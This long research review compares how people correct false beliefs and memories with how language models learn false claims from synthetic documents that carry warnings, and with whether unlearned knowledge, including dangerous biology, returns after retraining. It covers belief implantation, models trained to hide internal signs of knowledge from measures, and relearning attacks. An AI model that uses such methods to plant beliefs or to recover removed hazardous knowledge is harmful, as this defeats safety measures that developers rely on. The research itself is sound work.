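When people know that a particular statement is false, repetition generally makes them trust it less than a new one. Simply labeling a statement false seems to cancel the usual increase in belief from repetition without reversing it, but five estimates are too few to be sure. A general warning that some of the statements might be false made no significant difference. Asking people to judge each statement's truth on first reading helped, perhaps because it made them draw on what they already knew.

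The benefit of a label could also fade. Jacoby's participants knew which names were not famous, but a day later they mistook some of those names for famous ones.

### Undoing an implanted memory

Continued influence experiments use a story about strangers, whereas Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tried to undo false memories of people's own childhoods. The sample was 52 people with a median age of 23, according to the online magazine Inverse. The participants' parents described real events and helped choose two plausible ones that had not happened. The participants then discussed two true and two false events in three interviews.

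With very little suggestion, 27 per cent of participants had a false memory by the third interview. With strong suggestion, which included guided imagery and encouragement to try harder, 56 per cent did. A new interviewer then told participants that what feels like a memory may come from a photograph or a family story (source sensitisation), and that repeated requests to remember can create false memories (false memory sensitisation). Both techniques raise doubts about where a memory came from without declaring any particular event false.

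Afterwards the rates were about 15 and 25 per cent, roughly what they had been in the first interview. The techniques affected true memories less, so they did not simply make people doubt everything they remembered. A year later, after the researchers had revealed the deception, the rate of false memories was 5 per cent.

Participants' belief in the suggested event lasted longer than their memory of it. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report in *Unringing the bell* that after the two techniques, about 60 per cent of participants in the strong-suggestion condition still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it. Some may have been right, since the events were common ones, such as getting lost, and their parents could have forgotten them.

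Greene and colleagues then measured the effect of telling people the truth. They followed the 123 participants in the Irish repeat of the lost-in-the-mall study. After the second interview, the interviewer told participants that the research team had made up the story and explained why.

| Participants' own reports | Before the explanation | Straight after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the event | 13.8% | 11% | 6% |
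| Believe it without remembering it (before), or believe it (after) | 52% | 6.8% | 8% |

Belief fell at once, but the memories took longer to fade. Of the 13 people who still reported a memory straight after the explanation, nine no longer believed it. Richer and clearer memories were more likely to survive. Similarly, in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) used doctored videos to persuade people that they had performed certain actions. Learning the truth weakened the belief but left something like a memory behind.

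These results are relevant to models mainly for what they show about belief. They also suggest why an explanation can work when a bare denial fails. Greene's participants learned where the story had come from, which accounted for everything they had heard about it, whereas the warehouse students learned only that the closet was empty. One participant who still believed the mall story said that "it's just the whole scene, it makes sense".

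*Debriefing works* reports that after participants in a study using fake news stories were debriefed, their rate of false memories fell from 12 to 7.25 per cent at a later test. The rate fell even for fake stories they had not seen before.

### Training on documents with warnings

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested whether warnings prevent a model from learning a false claim. Slocum and colleagues had already noticed that a disclaimer at the top of each synthetic document didn't prevent this, so the new study used much stronger warnings. The researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python programming. They generated varied documents that treated each claim as true, as in ordinary SDF. They added several sentences before and after each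 document stating that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

For each claim, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen 3.5 (397 billion weights) on that claim's documents. They then asked each copy 50 questions of four kinds, including some designed to detect whether the copy was only repeating the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

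| How the model met the claim | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Training, no warnings | 92.4% |
| Training, with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |
| Training, with warnings and the true account | 39.9% |
| Training, with the denial inside the claim's own sentence | 0% and 7% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four points. In a stricter version, the researchers also put a reminder right before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and the model still learned it about as well. The model rejected most of the claims when it had the documents in its prompt, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it couldn't understand the warnings.

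The researchers added the true account, for example that Noah Lyles won the race. This reduced belief considerably, but a good deal remained, especially in the more plausible claims.

The last row comes from new documents on two claims, which used sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7 per cent is for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. After training on documents denying this, the model also denied it when asked openly, but it still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. The team suspected that the training had linked his name with dentistry. When they stopped the model from learning to predict words about dentistry, the figure fell to 1.6 per cent. The warehouse students who blamed arson but kept mentioning paint may likewise have linked paint with the fire without believing that it was the cause.

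The problem occurred when documents were labelled as fiction or gave the claim a 3 per cent probability of being true, as well as when they denied the claim. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12 per cent to more than 97 per cent with every qualifier tested. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 also learned claims despite warnings.

Models can learn behaviour in the same way. The team trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each beginning with a warning not to respond like this. One Qwen model picked up the bad behaviour about as often as it did without the warnings, though some other models did not.

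### Why training favours the claim

Training improves a model's prediction of every word, including those in the false sentences. A model could predict these sentences better by learning that Sheeran won the race. It could also learn that sentences about his victory appear in documents labelled as fabricated, and continue to deny the victory everywhere else.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to predict documents containing repeated warnings about a claim, such as that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, without coming to believe the claim. They trained the model on these documents together with 150 questions whose answers did not accept the claim. It learned to predict the documents and continued to deny the claim in conversation. Its prediction error on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra questions, so believing the claim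 gave no advantage in predicting the documents.

Mayne and colleagues then removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone. Belief rose quickly, especially for the more plausible claims. The researchers conclude that models have an inductive bias towards treating the claim as true, meaning that training tends to settle on that solution even though another fits equally well. The experiment supports the existence of this bias but doesn't show where it comes from, which they leave to later work.

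*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes the failure as a conditional learning problem. The model should learn to produce the claim only after a disclaimer, but it learns to produce it anywhere. On this view, the problem resembles backdoors, which are behaviours that developers or attackers tie to a trigger but that sometimes appear without it.

An unpublished test by Mayne's team fits this description. They put a paragraph stating the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the document that followed. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, possibly because it could predict the document by copying from the message, without storing the claim in its weights.

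Three features of the training might also contribute, and the experiments do not settle how much.

- **Learning rate.** This sets how far each step of training moves the weights. Many documents about one claim, with large steps, may push a model towards a crude solution that slower training on a more varied collection would avoid.
- **Adapters.** The team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Changing the size of that set made little difference up to the largest they could use, but they did not train all the weights.
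- **Unfamiliar documents.** Few texts on the internet interrupt themselves over and over to deny what they contain, so a model may never have learned how to learn from them. A small attempt to teach this gave mixed or negative results. A larger one, early in training, might do better.

Models learn from their original training that Harry Potter is fictional, so the bias can't be overwhelming in every setting. However, that training includes many texts that discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films. These texts resemble the true account in the experiment more than they resemble a warning. The researchers also asked models about retracted scientific papers, which usually carry only a short notice. In some cases a model repeated a paper's findings when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. The students in the warehouse experiment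 likewise remembered the correction but still relied on the paint in their answers. The retraction test was informal, and the models may have learned the findings from copies that predate the retraction.

### How well the human results predict the model's

Nobody designed the warehouse experiment and Negation Neglect for comparison, but their results look remarkably similar side by side:

| Treatment of the false claim | Students' answers in line with it | Trained model's belief rate |
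|---|---|---|
| Never presented | 2.10 | 2.5% |
| Presented as true | 4.32 | 92.4% |
| Presented and denied | 4.14 | 88.6% |
| Presented, denied and replaced | 2.60 | 39.9% |

If the difference between the first two rows is the full effect of the claim, a denial left 92 per cent of that effect in the students and 96 per cent in the model. A denial with a replacement left 23 per cent in the students and 42 per cent in the model.

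The similarity is misleading because the two columns measure different things. The students' column counts how often people used the paint to explain details of a story, which is much weaker than believing that paint caused the fire. In the experiment with the shop across the street, only 13 per cent of all the students named the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible, and some of them had never read a correction. The model, by contrast, asserted outright that a pop singer had won an Olympic sprint, which it had known to be false before training.

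Other human studies measure belief more directly and find that false claims have a much smaller remaining effect after a warning or correction. A label of "false" roughly cancels the effect of repetition, stronger signs that a claim is false reverse it, and an explanation from the researchers cut belief in the mall story by 87 per cent. Mayne's team see the illusory truth effect as the nearest human parallel to their result, and also note that such labels usually work on people. The human evidence therefore gives good reason to expect some trace of a false claim to remain despite a warning, but no reason to expect the claim to survive almost intact.

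People and models also differ in how much the wording matters. Johnson and Seifert compared a correction that explicitly denied the presence of paint and gas with one that only described the closet as empty. The explicit version led to slightly fewer mentions of the materials, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the model, moving the denial into the claim's own sentence reduced belief from near-total to almost none. This may be partly because the reworded documents never asserted the claim, whereas every corrected student had first read that the closet contained paint.

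A replacement account helps both people and models, perhaps for different reasons. People seem to need something to fill the gap in the story. Training a model on the real winner's name also gives it direct practice at producing the right answer, so it could improve because the two answers compete, even if there is no gap to fill. An experiment could test these explanations by adding equally frequent true statements about Noah Lyles that do not mention who won the race, and measuring whether belief in Sheeran's victory still falls.

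Timing also limits the comparison. The warehouse students read the claim first and the correction afterwards, while most of the models were trained on both in the same document. An engineer who has trained a model to believe that the Danube flows into the Adriatic, and now wants to reverse the edit, is also correcting an earlier claim. For that case, the results favour new documents stating that the Danube flows into the Black Sea and not the Adriatic, rather than copies of the old documents with warnings attached. The closest evidence is an informal test by Mayne's team, in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more outlandish claims, belief was near zero after training. But the model was trained on both kinds of document together, so the test doesn't show whether the same denials would reverse a belief established by earlier training.

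## Relearning experiments after forgetting or removal

If a model stops saying that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, the fact may be gone, or part of it may remain in the weights without affecting the answer. Teaching the model the fact again is one way to find out. If it learns faster than a similar model that never knew where the Danube ends, its earlier learning must have left something useful behind. This is the savings test that Ebbinghaus used on human memory.

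### Ebbinghaus's savings score

The score gives the effort saved in relearning as a share of the effort of first learning:

savings = (first learning − relearning) / first learning

Someone who takes 20 trials to learn a list and 12 to relearn it a month later saves eight of the 20 trials, a savings score of 40 per cent. The score is zero if relearning takes just as long, and negative if it takes longer.

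In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson reported that people showed savings for items they no longer recognised. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) cites this work as evidence that savings can reveal memories that recall and recognition tests both miss.

Part of any saving may come from practice, because people get better at memorising lists. Suppose the same person also learns a new list of similar items on the second occasion and takes 15 trials. Practice then accounts for five of the eight trials saved. The saving measured against the new list is (15 − 12)/15, or 20 per cent.

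A new list doesn't control for familiarity with the old items, so psychologists have also compared relearning an original pair, such as "dax–regal", with learning an altered one, such as "dax–sleek". The person has met "dax" before in both cases, so faster learning of "regal" suggests that some of the link between the two words has survived. But "regal" could also interfere with learning "sleek", which would make the saving look larger than it is.

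### Three histories for one invented fact

Zhou built similar controls into an experiment on Qwen 2.5, using a small version with 1.5 billion weights. There were 576 invented facts, each linking a made-up name to one of eight possible answers. One of them was that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Zhou left out any fact whose answer the model already ranked first, then gave copies of the model different histories:

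| History | What the copy learned |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha; Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control copy was exposed to both "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never learned that they belonged together. Repeated runs rotated each fact through every history, so a few unusually easy facts could not favour one history over another.

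Zhou then trained all the copies on the same series of new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 weight updates, Zhou retrained the copies separately on each of 192 facts reserved for the final test. The questions measuring progress were worded differently from the retraining sentences.

Zhou measured progress by the natural logarithm of the odds of the right answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. During the first 16 updates of relearning, the learned copies gained an average of 0.177 nats more than the control copies. That multiplies the odds by about 1.19, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 54 per cent.

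The advantage was small but appeared in all three runs, ranging from 0.160 to 0.209 nats. Copies that had learned a wrong answer did no better than the controls, with an average difference of −0.002 nats. Practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element therefore doesn't seem to explain the advantage, although interference from "queltrium" may have hidden some benefit from that practice.

To express the saving as effort, Zhou also taught the model facts it had never seen in any form. The model typically needed just under four updates to give the right answer a probability of 90 per cent. The learned copies reached that level about 0.69 updates sooner than the controls, a saving of about 18 per cent of the updates needed to learn a new fact. This figure is less certain than the one in nats because it depends on estimating what happened between the second and fourth updates, and in one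 of the three runs the confidence interval for the percentage included zero.

The most important limitation is that the model had only partly forgotten the facts. Before relearning began, the learned copies still favoured the right answers by about 0.4 nats more than the controls, a gap larger than the saving. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this gap, but the adjustment relied partly on extrapolating to facts with no initial gap.

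Zhou had planned to wait until the copies gave practically identical answers. They never met the chosen standard, which turned out to require a smaller gap than the one between two copies with the same history and different random seeds. Harsher training shrank the gap between the copies to about 0.09 nats, but only by damaging the model so badly that it answered at chance whatever its history. The experiment therefore shows savings for particular facts in one small model, but not for facts as thoroughly forgotten as those Nelson's participants could not recognise.

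### A forgotten first language

Children adopted from abroad often grow up speaking their new language like everyone around them, with no conscious memory of the old one. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) review evidence that some of the old language's sounds still leave a trace. Korean-born adoptees raised in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound distinctions unusually quickly. The advantage did not extend to grammar. In the Swedish study, adoptees scored below non-adopted Swedish speakers when judging whether Korean sentences were grammatical.

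These studies can't show whether the trace depends on something special about a young brain, because the adoptees heard their first language only in early childhood. Plantinga and colleagues tested whether such a trace could arise without any biological development by training speech-recognition models. In one version, they trained a model on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. The model lost its German within about 4,000 further updates and eventually recognised French as well as a model trained only on French.

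When the researchers retaught German to the model that had forgotten it, the model reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than one that knew only French. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had learned English before French, which plays the same role as a new list in Ebbinghaus's experiments. If the French-only model needed 100 steps, the model with forgotten German would need about 86 and the one with forgotten English about 98. Most of the saving therefore came from having learned German rather than from having learned another language first.

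The traces were strongest in the lowest layers, which process the raw sound before the model separates it into speech sounds such as "b" and "p". Swapping those layers with the French-only model's reduced the relearning advantage the most. However, learning a language is very different from learning a fact about a river, and these layers may have kept general features of German sounds without keeping any German words.

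The evidence that the model had forgotten German is also less direct than it looks. One part of the model processed sound and another wrote text. To test its German, the researchers joined the current sound-processing part to the original German text-writing part. Accuracy fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as with shuffled recordings. Some of that drop could have occurred because the two parts were no longer compatible, even if the sound-processing part still held useful information about German.

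*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, then on text that no longer used half the rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the missing rules. If relearning began after the network had stopped using the rules but before slower changes set in, it relearned most levels of the grammar faster than an untrained network learned them. But part of that advantage may have come from the rules that had stayed in the text, because an untrained network has to learn the whole grammar.

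### Retraining on other removed facts

Unlearning, unlike ordinary forgetting, deliberately targets the old answer. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether it removes that answer or only hides it. Retraining a model on a removed fact could simply teach it the fact again, so they retrained the model on some of the removed facts and tested it on the others.

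The facts had to be independent for this to work. One set consisted of twentieth-century events and their years, because knowing when one event happened is usually little help in dating another. The researchers divided each set into five parts, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They compared its score with that of the original model after the same retraining:

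recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy / original model's accuracy

With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every unlearning method tested on knowledge from the model's original training. The retraining data did not include the test answers, so most of them must have survived the unlearning.

Because the questions were multiple choice, guessing would keep the recovery rate above zero even if the knowledge had been completely removed. If the original model scored 60 per cent, a model that knew nothing and guessed 25 per cent correctly would have a recovery rate of 42 per cent. The 88 per cent recovery rate is still far too high for guessing to explain.

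The results were different for random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the models unlearned with those two methods did little better than guessing.

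Recently taught facts may be easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in two models that handle both images and text. Performance on facts added by further training dropped sharply during the first pass through the unlearning data, while performance on knowledge from the original training fell much more slowly. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts, so they may overstate how well the methods remove ordinary knowledge.

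A low recovery rate also can't prove that a fact is gone. Deeb and Roger built a model that still held a set of birthdays in its early layers, then trained only its later layers to hide them. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 per cent, and retraining it on some of them raised its accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. The test detected this form of hiding, but they acknowledge that it might fail if a model hid each fact in a different place.

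### A model that never learned the fact

Suppose an unlearned model needs 12 updates to relearn that the Danube flows into the Black Sea. Deeb and Roger point out that this number has no clear meaning without a baseline. Ebbinghaus could use the same person's first attempt, but a language model has no comparable first attempt because its original training mixes each fact with billions of words about other things. The best substitute is a matching model that never learned the fact and receives the same retraining. If that model needs 20 updates, the saving is again 40 per cent.

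The matching model should know everything else the unlearned model knows. A model that has never read where the Danube ends may still know that the river passes through Vienna and Belgrade and has a delta in Romania. It could guess that the river ends in the Black Sea before any retraining, or learn this from a single example. An untrained network, or one that knows nothing about European rivers, would learn it much more slowly. Comparing the unlearned model with either would make its faster relearning look like a trace of the removed fact, although much of the difference would come from knowledge that nobody tried to remove.

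*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) shows how much related knowledge can contribute to correct answers. It tests models that assign people's requests to categories. The researchers retrained models from a common starting point without some of the examples, then tested them on the missing ones. On one dataset, the models chose the correct category for 21 to 32 per cent of the missing examples when the categories had meaningful names, but for none when the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary codes. On another dataset, models given meaningful category names got between 51 and 78 per cent of the missing examples right.

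If an unlearned model relearns a fact faster than a properly matched model that never knew it, its earlier training has left something in the weights that helps it learn. This could be the complete answer, a weak link between the Danube and the Black Sea, or internal features that make the link easier to rebuild. There is stronger evidence that the answer itself survived when the model produces it after retraining on other material, as in Deeb and Roger's test, because the retraining did not supply the answer.

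### Filtering the original training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created models that had never learned much about dangerous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which automatic filters had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage. The filtered models did about as well on general tests as those trained on ordinary data, but scored roughly at chance on one test of the missing subject.

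The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). Earlier safeguards, which developers added after training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that leaving dangerous material out was much more durable than suppressing it later.

The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, and this test gives better evidence of hidden knowledge. The filtered models' scores on the removed subject did not change. Other models had learned the subject and then undergone circuit breaking, a method that disrupts their internal activity on harmful text, and their protection quickly wore off. The articles did not teach the subject, so the circuit-broken models must have retained much of it.

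The filtered models are an imperfect baseline for removing a particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so the models probably also missed harmless biology that would have made relearning easier. This may explain some of their slow progress. The models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, which fits the distinction between what a model has stored and what it can understand.

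The researchers also tried adding synthetic documents with false information about the dangerous material to make it even harder to learn. These documents may have slowed relearning slightly, but they offered no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and did not form a coherent false account. Coherence mattered a great deal in Slocum and colleagues' experiments with SDF.

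Suppressing a subject can leave a model slower to learn it than a model that never encountered it. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering medical data out of the original training with actively suppressing medical knowledge during it. The suppressed models needed substantially more retraining than the filtered ones to predict medical text as well as an ordinary model, so in Ebbinghaus's terms their savings were negative. Slow relearning may therefore show that a model resists learning a subject rather than that it lacks knowledge of it.

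### Copying the answers into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide perhaps the clearest evidence that models that give nearly identical answers can differ in what they retain. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model served as an oracle, a model never trained on the material to be removed.

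The researchers then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, a process called distillation, until the two models' predictions were almost the same. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

| Model | Earlier training in Korean | Speed of learning Korean afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Slow |
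| New network imitating the oracle | None | About the same as the oracle |
| Bilingual model imitating the oracle | Extensive | Much faster |

The bilingual model's weights still held something from its earlier training. Its advantage can't have come from knowing more English or from visibly better Korean, because its predictions matched the oracle's in both languages. The same pattern appeared when the team removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. These experiments tested broad abilities rather than single facts, so they don't show whether any particular Korean sentence or multiplication survived.

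Engineers rarely have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then distilled that model into a new network. The new network usually relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. It learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it has no access to knowledge that remains in that model's weights without affecting those outputs. Distillation helped less where the original unlearning had worked poorly.

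Training a new network takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried adding random noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the model by distillation. More noise made relearning slower but required more repair. At its strongest, this method matched the resistance to relearning of a model trained on filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train such a model.

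Psychologists can't run an equivalent experiment because they can't copy someone's behaviour into a person with no past. They have to infer from faster relearning that a memory trace remains, whereas Lee and colleagues could also build a comparison model with the same behaviour and no trace.

### Signs that knowledge will return

Several studies from 2026 try to predict, before anyone retrains a model, how much of its removed knowledge will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 unlearned models. The models had learned facts about invented authors, and other researchers had then used eight methods to remove some of those facts.

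Song and colleagues asked models about authors whose information had been removed, without giving the authors' names. When a model did not name the author, they used a Jacobian lens to check whether any part of the name was among the ten words its middle layers ranked highest. In 85 per cent of the models, this happened more often than in a model that had never learned about those authors. Two of the eight removal methods trained models to say that they didn't know. With one, the rate typically stayed at the original model's level. With the other, it typically fell about two-fifths of the way to the level of the model that had never learned about the authors.

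The team then retrained selected models on some of the removed authors and tested them on the rest. They gave the same retraining to the model that had never learned about these authors. Models with stronger internal signs of the missing names generally recovered faster and further. However, the measure could not predict which facts would return, so it is better for comparing unlearned models than for deciding whether a particular fact is gone.

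The test also stopped measuring removal when the researchers trained a model to score well on it. The internal signs became weaker, but more of the knowledge returned after retraining, because the model had learned to hide those signs. Sutradhar and Roger created a similar problem for measuring belief when they rewarded a model for not mentioning the prompt.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why relearning is often so fast. A model's internal activity varies much more in some directions than in others. They found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, which they call dominant components. Retraining reversed more than 90 per cent of the change in many of these directions, but much less of the change in minor components. Their simplified theory predicts

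share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the amount of variation in a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T equals 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses about 95 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation, the same amount of retraining reverses only about 3 per cent.

The researchers then designed an unlearning method to act on minor components. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, using multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity that the original model answered correctly 57.6 per cent of the time. The results below start from a method that pushes the outputs of the model's feed-forward components away from their original values:

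| Version of the method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Aimed at minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Dominant components removed from each update | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Both changes | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The new method made little difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from an existing technique that also avoids dominant components, but does so when calculating each update to the weights. The results therefore support the explanation, although how a method avoids those components matters a lot. Accuracy of 31.6 per cent is not far above guessing, but more retraining might restore more of the answers.

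It also matters which weights the unlearning changes. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the changes fall on weights used more for the material to be removed than for the material to be kept. Across 30 models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for the overall distance the weights moved. The measure clearly separates precise changes from diffuse ones, but it is much less useful for ranking methods that change nearly all the weights.

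One of their tests trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model only on material it was meant to keep. RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity, had lowered the score for extracting the removed answers to 0.105. This training raised it to 0.412. A model that had never learned the answers scored 0.064 before the same training and 0.063 afterwards. As with O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia articles, the knowledge that came back must have survived the unlearning.

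### Models too damaged to relearn

A model may also recover little because it no longer works properly. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, developed a way to recognise this. For each weight, their main measure estimates how sensitive the model's prediction error is to a small change in that weight:

F = average of (change in error / change in weight)²

They calculate this before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the target material, related material the model should retain, and unrelated Wikipedia articles. A large shift on the target material means unlearning has changed how the model processes it, while a large shift on the Wikipedia articles suggests general damage.

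The researchers then gave eleven unlearned versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama model the same modest amount of retraining. The target was knowledge of dangerous biology and cybersecurity:

| State after unlearning | Share of original accuracy lost on the target | Shift in F on unrelated text | Accuracy regained by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Under 1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
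| Changed but still working | 9–54% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Badly damaged | 55–59% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The almost unchanged models and the badly damaged ones seem equally resistant to relearning if we compare only the accuracy they regained. The almost unchanged models had never forgotten the material, so they had nothing to regain. The damaged models had dropped to chance on the target questions and had also lost much of their general ability. Only the models in the middle row had forgotten a substantial amount and still worked, and all of them regained some of what they had forgotten.

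Across all eleven models, larger shifts on the target text correlated with greater recovery (rank correlation 0.65). A large internal change therefore does not guarantee that unlearning has permanently removed anything. The sample is small, and a method's effects also depend on the model. RMU changed this Llama model substantially but barely changed a larger Qwen model.

Chen and colleagues found that general damage can distort other measures too. They added random noise to some models until performance collapsed. These models ended up far from their original weights, so they scored as highly resistant to relearning on a measure based only on distance.

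A damaged model may be slow to learn anything, so comparing it with a healthy model that never learned the material is not enough to tell whether the material is gone. Researchers could add a control like the new list in Ebbinghaus's test by teaching both models an unrelated invented fact, such as Myrorak's element, alongside the removed one. If the damaged model learns both facts slowly, its slow relearning is no evidence that the removed fact is gone.

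## Interventions in the brain and measurements inside models

Fast relearning suggests that a person or a model has kept something, but it doesn't show what remains or where. Neuroscientists can look more directly by interfering with memory traces in animals, and engineers can read and change a model's internal activity while it answers. Both want to know whether a missing answer is a storage failure, in which the information is gone, or an access failure, in which it is still there but the usual cue no longer retrieves it.

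### Disrupting a fear after recall

A new memory is fragile until the brain consolidates it, a process that seems to require neurons to make new proteins. The traditional view was that a memory no longer had this need once it had stabilised. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, tested this view with rats. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* sets out their procedure:

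1. Rats heard a tone paired with a shock to the feet and learned to freeze when they heard the tone.
2. A day later, in an unfamiliar box, they heard the tone without a shock, which reactivated the fear.
3. The researchers immediately infused anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, into the amygdala, a part of the brain that fear memories depend on.
4. The next day, the rats heard the tone again and the researchers measured how much they froze.

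The drug disrupted the fear whether the memory was one day or 14 days old when the tone reactivated it. Other rats received the drug without hearing the tone first and stayed afraid, so the drug alone doesn't explain the loss. The drug also had no effect when the researchers gave it six hours after the tone. Nader and colleagues concluded that recall makes a stable memory unstable for a few hours, during which the brain has to store it again. This proposed process is called reconsolidation.

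### Attempts to rewrite human memories

If recall makes human memories unstable too, therapists might be able to weaken traumatic ones. They can't use anisomycin. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* explains that the doses that cause amnesia in animals would be severely toxic to people. Some researchers have tried propranolol, a safer drug. Others have had people learn something new right after a reminder, hoping to overwrite the old memory.

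In 2003 Matthew Walker and colleagues had sixteen people practise tapping a sequence such as 4-1-3-2-4 on a keyboard. The next day, the participants briefly practised it again and then learned a different sequence. The researchers reported that by the third day, accuracy on the old sequence had fallen by about 57 per cent. People who learned the new sequence without first practising the old one again got better at the old one.

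Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated the experiment four times with 64 people in total. Accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on average. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results, favoured no effect by nearly six to one. Including an estimate of the original result reduced the ratio to about two to one, so the effect is doubtful but not ruled out.

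Another 48 people memorised ten-character sequences resembling phone numbers or passwords. On a scale where 1 is perfect recall, those who had a reminder before learning a new sequence scored 0.64 on the old one the next day, and those who had no reminder scored 0.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but reconsolidation predicts that the reminder would lower the score.

A better-known claim concerns extinction, in which a person repeatedly sees a feared cue without a shock until the fear fades. The fear often returns later, possibly because extinction adds a competing memory and leaves the original intact, although *Memory engram stability and flexibility* notes that researchers still debate this. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that a single reminder ten minutes before extinction stopped the fear from returning.

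In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) followed the same procedure with 62 people in each group. On the first day, participants saw blue and yellow squares, and one colour came with a mild shock to the wrist on six of its 16 appearances. On the second day, everyone went through extinction, half of them after a reminder. On the third day, the researchers measured how strongly participants' skin responded to the squares. Fear returned in both groups, with an increase of 0.21 with a reminder and 0.16 without one, on a scale adjusted for each person's response to the shocks.

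Chalkia and colleagues had planned to exclude people by the criteria in the 2010 report, but these removed far more participants than the report had described. They contacted the original researchers, who later reported in a correction that their sample had included 126 people, not 71, and that they had excluded some after judging their recordings by eye. The benefit of the reminder depended heavily on these exclusions. Chalkia's team also excluded about half of its recruits, mostly because they had not learned the fear, so its result applies to people who learn from occasional shocks.

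### The reply about boundary conditions

Defenders of reconsolidation reply that recall makes a memory unstable only under certain conditions, which the failed replications may not have met. One proposed condition is that the reminder must be surprising. *Are fear memories erasable?* describes evidence that a memory updates only when what happens differs from what the person or animal expected.

Surprise does not explain the tapping results very well. Walker's participants practised the whole sequence as usual, so the reminder should not have surprised them, yet they were the ones who reportedly lost the sequence. The fear studies also fit this explanation poorly. Leaving out a shock should be most surprising when the shock has always followed the cue, but the studies that reported success tended to pair the cue with a shock less often.

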